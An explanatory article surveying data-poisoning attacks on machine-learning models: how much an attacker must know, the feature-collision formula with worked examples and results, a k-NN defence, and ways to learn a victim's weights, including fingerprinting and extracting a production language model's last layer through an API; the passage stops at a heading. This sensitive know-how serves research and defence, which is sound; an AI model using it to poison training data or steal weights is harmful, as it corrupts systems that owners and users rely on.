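# What a data-poisoning attacker needs to know, and whether secrecy is a defence

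## Data poisoning and the kinds of attacker knowledge

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, the owner unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model makes mistakes that benefit the attacker. Researchers differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model, and they often use the same terms for quite different assumptions.

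*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the attack with a security system that classifies images of luggage. To build such a system, the owner collects images of bags and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". These labelled images are the training set. The classifier is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose output depends on many adjustable values, the weights. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture. Training starts from some initial weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels (the loss), and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

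Only the last layer sorts images into classes. The layers before it, called the feature extractor, turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer draws a boundary through the space of possible features, with "safe" on one side and "unsafe" on the other. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked InceptionV3, an image network that gives each image 2,048 features, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Two images can look different to a person and still have nearly the same features. Their feature-collision attack exploits this by making each poison (a training example that the attacker places or alters) look like a member of one class while having almost the same features as an image from another.

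A poisoning attacker tampers with a model's training data, either before the first training run or, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) adds, when the owner updates a model already in use. An evasion attacker instead changes the input to a finished model. In the luggage case, the poisoner makes small changes to a few training images. A human inspector accepts them and labels them correctly, which makes this a clean-label attack. The scanner then does well on the owner's test images and works normally until the attacker's bag goes through.

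### Three goals

That bag is the target, the particular test input whose classification the attacker wants to change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three attacker goals, one of which is to get a particular target misclassified. To make clean-label poisons for the target, the attacker starts from base examples, which are ordinary images from the class the attacker wants the model to put the target in, here "safe".

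A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the trigger were a certain sticker, the poisoned scanner would pass any bag that carried it. The third kind of attack aims to lower accuracy in general, making the scanner useless to its owner. Security researchers call this an attack on availability. They class targeted and backdoor attacks as attacks on integrity, because the system otherwise keeps working. A general loss of accuracy is the easiest of the three to notice, since it shows up in the owner's routine tests.

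What the attacker needs depends on the goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker must choose the target in advance and have an image of it. Cinà and colleagues count this as a separate item of knowledge, which they say earlier work had not made explicit. They note that poisons designed for one test image are not expected to work on another, even one of the same class. Backdoor attackers don't need to know which bag will come, but they must be able to put the trigger on it. *MetaPoison* (2020) stresses that targeted poisoning requires no control over inputs once the model is in use. An attacker who only wants to spoil the scanner needs neither an image of a target nor control over those inputs.

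### Reading, querying and writing

Discussions of "access" often fail to distinguish four things. Reading the model means having its architecture and weights. Querying it means submitting inputs and receiving answers, as any customer of an online service can do without seeing the architecture or weights. Reading the training data means seeing the examples the owner uses, and writing to it means adding examples or changing existing ones. Writing to the training data is the only kind of access a poisoner must have, and a person can have any one of the four without the others.

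Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants a competitor's messages marked as spam. She can add examples to the spam filter's training set by emailing people in the organisation that uses it, although she has never seen the filter or the rest of its data. Someone who downloads a public image collection, by contrast, can study every picture but cannot change the owner's copy. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model but not the training data because, they argue, many owners reuse well-known published networks as feature extractors. A customer of an online classifier may only be able to query it.

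Queries are less useful to a poisoner than to an evader, who can probe the model they want to fool. A poisoner can only query an earlier version of the model, or wait for the retrained one and find out whether the attack has already worked. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) assume the attacker can't query the victim's model at all, which they consider realistic for autonomous vehicles and surveillance systems. Their attacker instead collects data similar to the victim's and trains substitute models on it. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks without direct knowledge of the model use this method.

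Write access also varies. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can place or alter. Geiping and colleagues usually set it below 1 per cent of the training set and limit how far each pixel may change. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studies the poisoning of regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and notes that researchers have rarely considered shares above 20 per cent. Some attackers can also choose the labels of their poisons. In the most extreme case, an owner may hire an outside firm to do all the training, and a dishonest firm would then already know the architecture and the method.

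### Why "white-box" is ambiguous

In evasion the term white-box is clear enough: the attacker has the weights of the model under attack. In poisoning those weights do not yet exist. Jagielski and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one optimisation nested inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the set of poisons, L the loss that the owner minimises, and W the error that the attacker wants to cause on some untainted data D′. The attacker then has to

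choose P to maximise W(D′, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

Here θ\* stands for the victim's final weights. They depend on P, which the attacker is still choosing, so the attacker cannot observe them beforehand. At most, an attacker can know the starting model, the training method and the other data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists what a worst-case attacker would know: the architecture, the initial weights, the data, the order in which training uses them, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each step). An attacker who knew all of this, including the random choices, could in principle run the training in advance and predict θ\*. If any item were missing, the result would be only an estimate. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason why poisoning an unknown model is harder than evading one, since the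 poisoner must anticipate a boundary that training on the poisons has yet to produce, rather than one that is unknown but already fixed.

Researchers nonetheless list trained weights among the things a white-box poisoner knows. Jagielski and colleagues do this for linear regression, where it makes little difference because anyone with the data and the algorithm can compute the parameters. With deep networks, the weights must belong to some model other than the one the victim ends up with. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of six attacks, calls a test white-box when the victim uses the same pretrained feature extractor that the attacker was given. The victim always trains a new final layer on the poisoned data, so a white-box attacker in this benchmark knows most of the final model. In other papers, "white-box" may mean that the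 attacker knows only the weights from which training began.

### One vocabulary, several meanings

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box are most useful when defined by what the attacker knows about the model relevant to a given study. A white-box attacker knows the model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows neither. These terms don't specify whether the attacker can send queries or what training data the attacker has, so a study has to state both.

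Published papers use these terms more loosely. Jagielski and colleagues call their weaker attacker black-box, although he knows the features and the learning algorithm and lacks only the training data and the trained parameters. Two years later, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, studied the same problem under the same assumptions but called them grey-box, and said in a footnote that the earlier paper had mislabelled them. Their own description is also slightly inconsistent, because they first say the attacker knows the learning algorithm and a paragraph later say he has no information about it. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *De-Pois*, a black-box attacker doesn't know the data, feature values, algorithm or parameters and has only a similar dataset.

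The meaning of "grey-box" varies just as much. For Geiping and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights or how the training run shuffles and randomly alters its images. In *PACOL* (2023), which concerns models that learn a series of tasks, the attacker doesn't know the parameters or the exact training data. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) applies the term to an attacker who may know the model, its parameters and the training set, and lacks only knowledge of the defence, though many authors would call that white-box.

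| Work | Term | Architecture or algorithm | Trained weights | Victim's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | black-box | yes | no | no, but substitute data |
| Wen and colleagues | grey-box | yes (later denied) | no | no, but substitute data |
| Chen and colleagues | black-box | no | no | no, but similar data |
| Geiping and colleagues | grey-box | yes | no | full set not required |
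| *PACOL* | grey-box | yes | no | no, but a sample from the same task |
| *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* | grey-box | possibly | possibly | possibly |

Such differences also appear in the surveys. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define white-box attacks as those where the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training set, and they cite *Poison Frogs!* as an example. But in that paper, Shafahi and colleagues state that their attacker has no knowledge of the training data. A reader who relied on the survey would think the paper's feature-collision attack requires more knowledge than it does.

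### The four dimensions of the FAIL model

One way to describe an attacker's knowledge more precisely is to list its components instead of using a single label. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli list four: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The attacker has either the real version of each or a substitute. They add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something. For example, anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that its owner trained it on pictures of those animals.

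Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, go a step further and put knowledge and control into the same scheme. The name FAIL stands for its four dimensions:

- Features: which of the attributes that describe an example the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to craft the poisons, and how close it is to the victim's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
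- Leverage: which features of an example the attacker can change.

"Features" here means the attributes that go into a classifier, such as the actions a program performs, and not the numbers that a network computes internally. The two are linked, because a network trained on only some of the attributes will compute different numbers. Leverage concerns how freely the attacker can shape each poisoned example, and is separate from the poison budget, which limits the number of poisoned examples.

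Suciu and colleagues motivate the scheme with the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture is public, but its training data are private because the company collects them from its customers' machines. Some of its features are familiar, such as the system calls that a program makes, while the company keeps others secret, such as a score for the program's reputation. The attacker therefore knows a lot about the algorithm, little about the instances and something about the features, which a single scale from white-box to black-box cannot show. Leverage is also partial, because a malware writer can change which system calls the program makes but can presumably affect its reputation score only indirectly. According to Suciu and colleagues, security companies tend to hide features rather than algorithms, whereas researchers who test whether attacks carry over to unknown models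 have mostly varied the algorithm.

Gaps along the four dimensions hinder the attacker in different ways. An attacker who doesn't know some of the features or the right algorithm has to craft poisons against an approximation of the victim's model. An attacker with too few instances may exploit a gap in his own data that the victim's larger set fills, and so overestimate how well the attack will work. An attacker with low leverage can't change some features, which restricts where in feature space he can place poisons. Those features may also cancel the effect of the ones he changes, so that he needs more poisons for the same result.

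### How the victim trains

How much an attacker gains from knowing a model also depends on what the owner does with it after the data is poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguish three settings: a frozen feature extractor, end-to-end fine-tuning and training from scratch. Other papers use these terms differently. Cinà and colleagues say "fine-tuning" when the extractor stays frozen, and Shafahi and colleagues say "end-to-end training" when training starts from pretrained weights.

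In frozen-extractor transfer learning, the owner takes a pretrained feature extractor, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a new last layer on his own images. This is common where labelled images are scarce. An attacker with a copy of the extractor can compute the exact features that the victim's finished model will assign to any image, including the target and the poisons. The attacker is uncertain only about where the new layer will place the decision boundary. Knowing the weights helps the attacker most in this setting, because training on the poisons cannot change the extractor.

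End-to-end fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained network, but the owner keeps training all its layers. The attacker's copy matches the network at the start and becomes less accurate as training proceeds. The poison itself causes part of this change. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on a poisoned set, its early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its base class, and the decision boundary hardly shifted. When the feature extractor was frozen, the boundary had to rotate to place the poison in the base class, which placed the target there too.

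An owner who trains from scratch starts with random weights and learns every layer from the poisoned data. The attacker may know the architecture and the training method, but there is no earlier model to steal or download, so any weights used to design the poisons come from a substitute model. Geiping and colleagues report that feature collision and related attacks, which were designed for feature extractors that barely change, are much less effective in this setting. An attack can still succeed without the owner's weights. *MetaPoison* presents what it describes as the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random initial weights.

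## What a feature-collision attack needs to know

Shafahi and colleagues designed the feature-collision attack against model owners who reuse a published feature extractor and train only the last layer. They compute each poison from a short formula, and its symbols show what the attacker must have.

### The formula

The attacker picks a target t and a base example b, and looks for the image

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

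"Argmin over x" means the x that makes the expression as small as possible. The function f is the feature extractor, and f(x) is the list of features it computes for x. The double bars with a square stand for a squared distance, which is found by subtracting one list from the other entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. So ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the last layer receives almost the same numbers for the poison as for the target, and ‖x − b‖² is small when the poison's pixels almost match those of the base example. The number β sets how much weight the pixel difference gets relative to the feature difference. If β is too large, the poison looks ordinary but its features stay too far from the target's, and if it is too small, a labeller may notice something wrong with the picture.

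When the feature extractor is frozen, training on the poison p has to rotate the decision boundary until p is on the base side. The target is not in the training set, so the loss does not rise if the target also ends up on that side.

Zhu and colleagues' condition for success is that the poison must be closer to the target in feature space than to the new boundary. The target is then certain to be on the poison's side. The attacker can compute the poison's distance to the target but not its distance to the boundary, called its margin, because the margin depends on the owner's other training examples. An attacker without those examples can at best make the distance to the target very small, and even that may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues draw a two-dimensional case in which the poisons are the closest training points to the target and the attack still fails.

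| Ingredient | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|
| f | the extractor's architecture and weights |
| t | the exact image that the model will later classify |
| b | one ordinary image from the base class |
| β | nothing (the attacker tunes it by looking at the results) |
| weights of the last layer | nothing (they are not in the formula) |
| the owner's other training examples | nothing (they are not in the formula) |

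The base example could be any suitable photograph, including one from outside the owner's collection. Shafahi and colleagues took theirs from the test set. The attacker needs much more exact knowledge of the target. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image left to right after making the poisons, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92 to 7 per cent. They regard mirroring as mild compared with the changes a physical object undergoes in different conditions. In the luggage example, even an attacker who owned the bag would need a scan very close to the one the machine will take on the day.

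### How the attacker computes a poison

The extractor is too complicated for anyone to solve the formula directly, so Shafahi and colleagues start from the base example and improve it by repeating two steps. The mismatch in features is L(x) = ‖f(x) − f(t)‖².

The forward step reduces the mismatch:

x̂ = x − λ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel giving how fast the mismatch grows as that pixel gets brighter. Subtracting a small multiple λ of the gradient changes each pixel in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's. The attacker computes the gradient by working backwards through the extractor layer by layer, using the weights of every layer.

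The backward step pulls the picture back towards the base example:

new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

This is a weighted average of the altered picture and the original, which the attacker can compute without knowing anything about any model. The two steps change the picture in opposing ways, and it settles when those changes cancel out.

Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the features of the poison and target were less than 3 units apart. They based that threshold on the smallest distance between any two training images, so they used the training data for this one setting, even though the formula contains none. An attacker without the data could presumably run all 1,000 rounds or measure distances in a similar collection of images.

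### An invented example with two-number inputs

The following numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand. Each input is a pair (x1, x2) instead of an image. The base example is (0, 0) and the target is (10, 0). The extractor, which the attacker knows, produces a single feature:

f = x1 + 10·x2.

The base example has feature 0 and the target has feature 10. Because f is ten times as sensitive to x2 as to x1, the attacker can raise the feature from 0 to 10 with a small change in x2. The poison (0, 1) has the target's feature, 10, but is only 1 unit from the base example and about 10 units from the target.

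Suppose the owner has two training examples of the target's true class, (9, 0) and (12, 0), with features 9 and 12. For simplicity, suppose the last layer uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the training example with the closest feature. Without the poison, the target's nearest neighbour is the example at 9, so the model classifies the target correctly. Once the poison is added, the nearest neighbour is the poison at 10, so the model gives the target the base label.

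With λ = 0.004 and β = 1, the algorithm finds nearly the same poison. The gradient at the base example is (−20, −200), so the forward step leads to (0.08, 0.8). The backward step shrinks this very slightly, giving a feature of about 8.05. If the attacker stopped here, the attack would fail because the example at 9 is closer to the target. After one more round the feature is about 9.6, and the attack succeeds because the poison is now closer. The attacker has never seen the examples at 9 and 12, so they can't tell which round is enough and have to keep going.

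Now suppose the owner uses a different extractor,

g = x1 + 2·x2.

The target still has feature 10 and the true-class examples still have 9 and 12, but the poison (0, 1) has feature 2. The nearest neighbour is again the example at 9, and the attack fails. An attacker who knew g could have used (0, 5), which has feature 10 under g but would be useless under f, where it has feature 50. Each poison exploits an oddity of one extractor, and the attacker cannot learn from the input itself which oddity the owner's extractor has.

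### One poison against a frozen extractor

For their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3 with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. They froze every layer but the last, which they trained from random starting values to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They made a single poison image for one test image, added it to the 1,800 clean images, trained the last layer again and checked how the model classified that test image. They repeated this for 1,099 test images, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish.

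All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The model's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other test images, which started at 99.5 per cent, fell by 0.2 per cent on average and 0.4 per cent at worst, so an owner running routine tests would have seen almost no change. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. Shafahi and colleagues infer that the attack may work even if the owner trains the last layer with poorly chosen settings. If so, the attacker doesn't need to know those settings either.

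They also warn that success in every trial is not generally possible, and explain why it happened here. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, one for each feature, and the training set had 1,801 examples, each of which puts one condition on the weights. With more weights than conditions and no duplicate images, some choice of weights satisfies every condition, including the poison's. The model was therefore certain to overfit, meaning that it would fit every training example, however odd. With many more training images, the last layer might misclassify the poison, and the target would then probably stay in its own class.

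Conference reviewers of Shafahi and colleagues' paper asked whether the attack depended on overfitting and whether it would work with more than two classes. The paper's supplement shows that it can work with three. After 900 cats were added as a third class, the attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets. This does not settle the question about overfitting, because the last layer had 6,144 weights and only about 2,700 examples, so it could still overfit. Knowing the extractor does not guarantee success. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also gave the attacker the extractor, and feature collision worked in only 15 to 35 per cent of their trials.

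Feature collision used far less of the owner's data than an earlier attack on the same network and task, and did better with one poison. In the earlier attack, described in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated how slightly changing a training image would affect the loss on a target, and altered the image accordingly. The estimate used the whole training set, and they retrained the model after every round of changes. By altering one image out of 1,800, they flipped the model's predictions on 335 of 591 targets, or 57 per cent. With two images they flipped 77 per cent, and with ten they flipped all but one.

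The comparison is not quite even, though, because the two papers measured changes to the image differently, as one reviewer pointed out. Shafahi and colleagues report that they still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 255, which they give as the limit in the earlier work. But Koh and Liang describe a tighter limit, which required the altered image to keep the same pixel values after rounding. Koh and Liang also expected their attack to get harder as the training set grew because it relied on the model overfitting to the altered image, which is much the same reason that Shafahi and colleagues gave.

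### When the owner retrains every layer

A single poison did not work when Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train. They started with a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, already trained on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then trained it for ten more passes with the poison included. The poison was a frog and the target an aeroplane. Retraining moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of the aeroplanes.

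Their explanation is that the poison exploits imperfections in the early layers, which respond too strongly to certain faint patterns, and that the poison's own label leads training to correct them. The poison is labelled "frog" but has the features of an aeroplane, so its loss is large. When every layer can change, training can reduce that loss by making the early layers less sensitive to the faint pattern. In the invented example, if training reduced the factor 10 in f to 2, the extractor would become g, the poison's feature would drop from 10 to 2, and the collision would be gone.

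To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues mixed a faint copy of the target into each base example before optimising it. They call this watermarking. At an opacity of 30 per cent, the new base is

0.3·t + 0.7·b.

The poison now shares real visual content with the target, so some resemblance remains even if the network learns to ignore a faint pattern. With the invented numbers, the overlay moves the base from (0, 0) to (3, 0). A poison at (3, 0.7) has feature 10 under f. Its feature under g is 4.4, up from 2 without the overlay, but still too far from the target's 10.

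The attacks also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different frog image. To resist them, the network would have to learn features that separate all 50 from the target while keeping the target among the aeroplanes. In the successful attacks it did not, and the target moved into the base class along with the poisons. The boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree, so the attack works differently here than in the frozen case.

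Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack with 1 to 70 poisons, running 30 trials for each number. The attack succeeded more often with more poisons, and with 50 it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. It succeeded less often when they reduced the opacity of the overlay to 20 per cent. They counted a trial as a success only if the model classified the target as the base class, not as some third class.

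For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53 per cent on random targets and 70 per cent on the 50 aeroplanes that the original network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. An attacker with a copy of the model can find such targets by running candidates through it. Knowing the weights is therefore useful even before the attacker makes any poisons, provided the attacker can choose the target.

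An attacker needs only a picture of the target to make the overlay, but the weights still mattered when Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack by leaving out one component at a time. The attack failed without the overlay, when all the poisons came from a single base image, and when they skipped the optimisation that uses the extractor. The evidence is thin because they show these results for only one aeroplane.

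Other aspects of the experiment make the 60 per cent hard to generalise. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the owner fine-tuned the network on the images it had already learned from, plus the poisons. This corresponds to an attacker getting poisons into the training set just before the last few passes, whereas an owner usually adapts a public network to new images. A reviewer of Shafahi and colleagues' paper also objected that the frozen and fully trained tests used different networks and different images. The gap between 100 and 60 per cent therefore can't be attributed to freezing alone, although the recorded movement of the features supports that explanation.

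The poisons may also be more visibly altered than the term "clean-label" suggests. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30 per cent overlay is often hard to spot in such small pictures, while a 50 per cent overlay is noticeable. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a poison made from a picture of a cat that is no longer recognisable as a cat. Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to the formula, which requires every entry in a list of hundreds or thousands of features to match the target's. The easiest way to match so many features is often to draw parts of the target into the poison.

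An owner who has the same extractor can also look for the collision. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack with 50 overlaid poisons. They compared each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and discarded it if its label differed from the most common label among them. A poison frog has mostly aeroplanes around it, so this check removed 799 of 800 poisons. It also removed 0.6 per cent of the clean images. The attacker in this test did not try to avoid the check.

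### Which owners the assumption fits

Reviewers of the paper by Shafahi and colleagues questioned its assumption that the attacker knows the model but not the training data. One said that perhaps the main limitation was that the attacker needs both the architecture and the trained parameters. Another found it "somewhat weird" that an attacker would know the model and its gradients but not its training data.

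The combination is less odd given the paper's defence that owners often reuse published networks such as ResNet and Inception. A company that makes luggage scanners might download InceptionV3, freeze it and train a last layer on its own confidential scans. The extractor would then be public and the scans private, as the attack assumes. The last layer would also be private, but the formula doesn't use it.

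The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) calls feature collision well suited to this kind of transfer learning. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends feature collision beyond image classifiers to attack systems that generate pictures from text. Developers tune some of these systems with a reward model, which scores pictures. The scoring depends on a frozen image encoder, and the attack makes harmless-looking pictures collide with a malicious concept in that encoder.

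This justification applies when the owner freezes a public extractor and the attacker knows which one. It is weaker when the owner starts from public weights and then trains every layer. In the 2018 experiments, attacks on models trained that way needed dozens of poisons and the overlay to succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

It does not apply to an owner who trains from random weights, has built a private extractor whose weights have not leaked, or uses a public network without revealing which one. In the last case, anyone can get the weights, but the attacker does not know which network to use. Zhu and colleagues note that a small feature distance in one extractor does not guarantee a small distance in another, so the attacker has to identify the network, guess it, or make poisons that work on several candidates at once.

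## Whether an attacker can obtain the architecture and weights

To compute a feature collision, an attacker must run the victim's feature extractor and backpropagate through it, which requires both the architecture and the weights. The easiest way to get them is to download a public model that the victim also uses, and the hardest is to steal a file from a well-guarded laboratory. Sending queries to a model falls between these in difficulty and can reveal a good deal about it, but most of that information isn't what an attacker needs to compute a collision.

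### Public models and published descriptions

When an owner reuses a public network, an attacker can download the same network and get the whole extractor. The attacker still doesn't know how many of its layers the owner copied, whether the owner kept training them, or what new layers the owner added.

The attacker needs the same weights as the victim, and the model's name may not be enough to find them. AlexNet, for example, is an architecture for which more than one organisation has published trained weights. These versions have the same layers but different weights, so a poison made on one may not collide with the target in another.

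Research papers and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) often say which network a system uses. This tells an attacker the architecture, and if the network is public, the attacker can find the weights too. Developers of the largest language models now often withhold even the architecture. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omits the model's architecture and size, and that Google kept the same details of PaLM 2 private.

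Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. An owner can therefore build on public weights without giving up much capability, but a poisoner can download the same weights.

### Identifying the starting model

Some owners use a public network without saying which one. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can often find out from the model's answers, even if each answer is only a label. The attacker collects candidate networks, takes an ordinary photograph x, and computes a second image for each candidate extractor F:

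x′ = argmin over z of ‖F(z) − F(x)‖,

where z can be any image with valid pixel values. This is almost the feature-collision formula, but without the term that keeps a poison close to its base example. That term is unnecessary here because no labeller will see x′, which often looks like noise.

The attacker then sends both images to the victim's model. If the victim uses F, the two images have nearly the same features and should get the same label. If the victim uses a different extractor, the images' features probably differ, and the labels may too.

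The invented extractors from the previous section, f = x1 + 10·x2 and g = x1 + 2·x2, show how this works. Under f, the inputs (10, 0) and (0, 1) both have feature 10. Under g, their features are 10 and 2. A model that gives the two inputs different labels therefore can't be using f. If it gives them the same label, the attacker learns less, because 10 and 2 may be on the same side of the boundary under g. So the attacker sends many pairs and chooses the candidate whose pairs most often get the same label.

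This test is especially useful to a poisoner because each pair is itself a collision. If the pairs made for one candidate keep getting matching labels, the attacker learns the network's likely identity and sees that collisions computed on it carry over to the victim. A poison must also look like an ordinary member of its class.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method with seven candidates, including two versions of AlexNet from different sources and two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19. They used six image collections to build 18 classifiers on each candidate's frozen extractor, 126 in all. They identified the right network every time with 100 pairs per candidate, and 50 pairs per candidate, or 700 queries for all seven, were also enough.

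The method is less reliable when the true network is not among the candidates. The researchers built 18 classifiers on GoogLeNet, which they had left off the candidate list, and trained another 36 from scratch. The test should have matched none of these 54 classifiers to a candidate, but it matched 10. An attacker who trusted such a result would make poisons for the wrong extractor.

Candidates are also harder to tell apart when the victim's model has only a few classes. Pairs made for VGG19 matched between 66 and 86 per cent of the time on classifiers that used VGG16 to sort dogs from cats, but between 4 and 13 per cent on classifiers with 100 classes. A luggage scanner that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" would be one of the harder cases, although the researchers did identify all their two-class models.

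In most of the tests the attacker knew how many layers the owner had copied. When the attacker had to work this out as well, the method still identified all 126 classifiers whose owner had dropped the last block of layers, but only 83 of 126 when the owner had dropped the last two. Accuracy also tended to fall as the owner fine-tuned more blocks, especially in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics that change as the network trains on new data. In these cases the starting weights would also be less useful to a poisoner.

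An attacker can identify a frozen extractor by querying the model before the owner trains on the poisons, since that training won't change the extractor. This doesn't work if outsiders can't query the model.

Short answers can also reveal which language model produced them. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses requests such as "Name a color". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also tends to repeat some unusual ones of its own. The method counts answers and doesn't require training a classifier. Given forty answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. In a separate check of 96 online services, 92 appeared to be running the model they claimed.

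Identifying an unmodified model from a list is easier than identifying the model that an owner started from and then trained further. *TokenPrint* (2026) tests a method for the harder task, with 33 candidate starting models. The method compares the tokens (words or parts of words) that models tend to produce, using readings from close to the last layer, which an ordinary customer can't see. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had built four of the test models from Alibaba's Qwen models. The true starting model ranked first for one of them and second for the other three, each time behind a close relative from the same developer. That may be accurate enough to settle a dispute about where a model came from, but a poisoner who relied on the top-ranked candidate would have had similar but wrong weights in three of the four cases.

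Many lineage tests need some inside access. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) requires grey-box access, and REEF, a method described in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), compares the hidden layers of two models. An auditor may have such access, but a poisoner who could read the hidden layers would already have much of what they were looking for. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) warns that methods using only outputs are sensitive to randomness in how a model chooses its words, and that paraphrasing can defeat them. Similarly, according to *CSF* (2026), fine-tuning changes an image generator's style so much that standard image features group models by style instead of by origin.

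### Extracting weights through an API

If the victim's model is not built on a public one, the attacker may try to work out its weights from its answers. Most companies let customers send inputs to their models and receive outputs through an API. Researchers have recovered nearly exact copies of small, simple networks in this way. Carlini and colleagues explain that these methods don't work on commercial language models because those models are far larger, contain more complicated parts and return answers of limited precision. The models also take words instead of continuous numbers, so an attacker can't make a tiny change to an input and measure the effect.

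Carlini and colleagues instead recovered the last layer. A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a prompt p, the scores are

z = W·g(p).

Here g(p) is the list of h features that the rest of the network computes, and W is the last layer, a table of weights with one row per token. The vocabulary size is much larger than h. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the open LLaMA models.

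An attacker can find h from this difference in size. Suppose a model has only two features and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each prompt produces five scores, but every set of scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W. After two suitable prompts, the attacker can write the scores for any further prompt as a combination of the first two sets. In a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than h prompts and counts how many sets are linearly independent, which gives h. A standard decomposition of the same data then gives W·G, the last layer multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix G.

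Commercial APIs did not return all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary until they had every token's score relative to the reference.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had 1,024 and 2,048 features, for $1 and $2 respectively. Recovering the whole last layer, apart from the unknown G, cost $4 and $12. Finding the number of features in two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800, but the researchers withheld those numbers at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes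 were correct.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers had suggested was to stop customers from raising token scores and reading log-probabilities in the same query, because doing both made the attack ten times cheaper. This defence does not remove the risk completely, because the researchers also found ways to recover the scores without log-probabilities, although the best of these needed 3.7 queries per score instead of about a quarter of a query. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness in 2024.

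The collision formula uses every part of the model except the last layer, which is the only layer that Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers before the last are not linear.

The extracted layer lets an attacker check whether two prompts have the same final features, because W·G and a prompt's scores are enough to calculate its features up to the unknown table G. This requires at least h scores per prompt, where h is the number of features. With 2,048 features and four scores per query, checking one prompt takes about 512 queries. The attacker would also have no gradient showing how to change a prompt to bring its features closer to another's, so at most they could test collisions found in some other way.

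Carlini and colleagues cite two other attacks that each recover part of a model. In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered the private last layer of a model that used a public extractor. An attacker with that layer knows where the current boundary lies, which could help them choose a target close to it, although the owner will move the boundary by retraining. In 2020, Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker running a program on the same server as a language model could learn the size of every hidden layer. That gives part of the architecture but none of the weights.

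### Imitation by distillation

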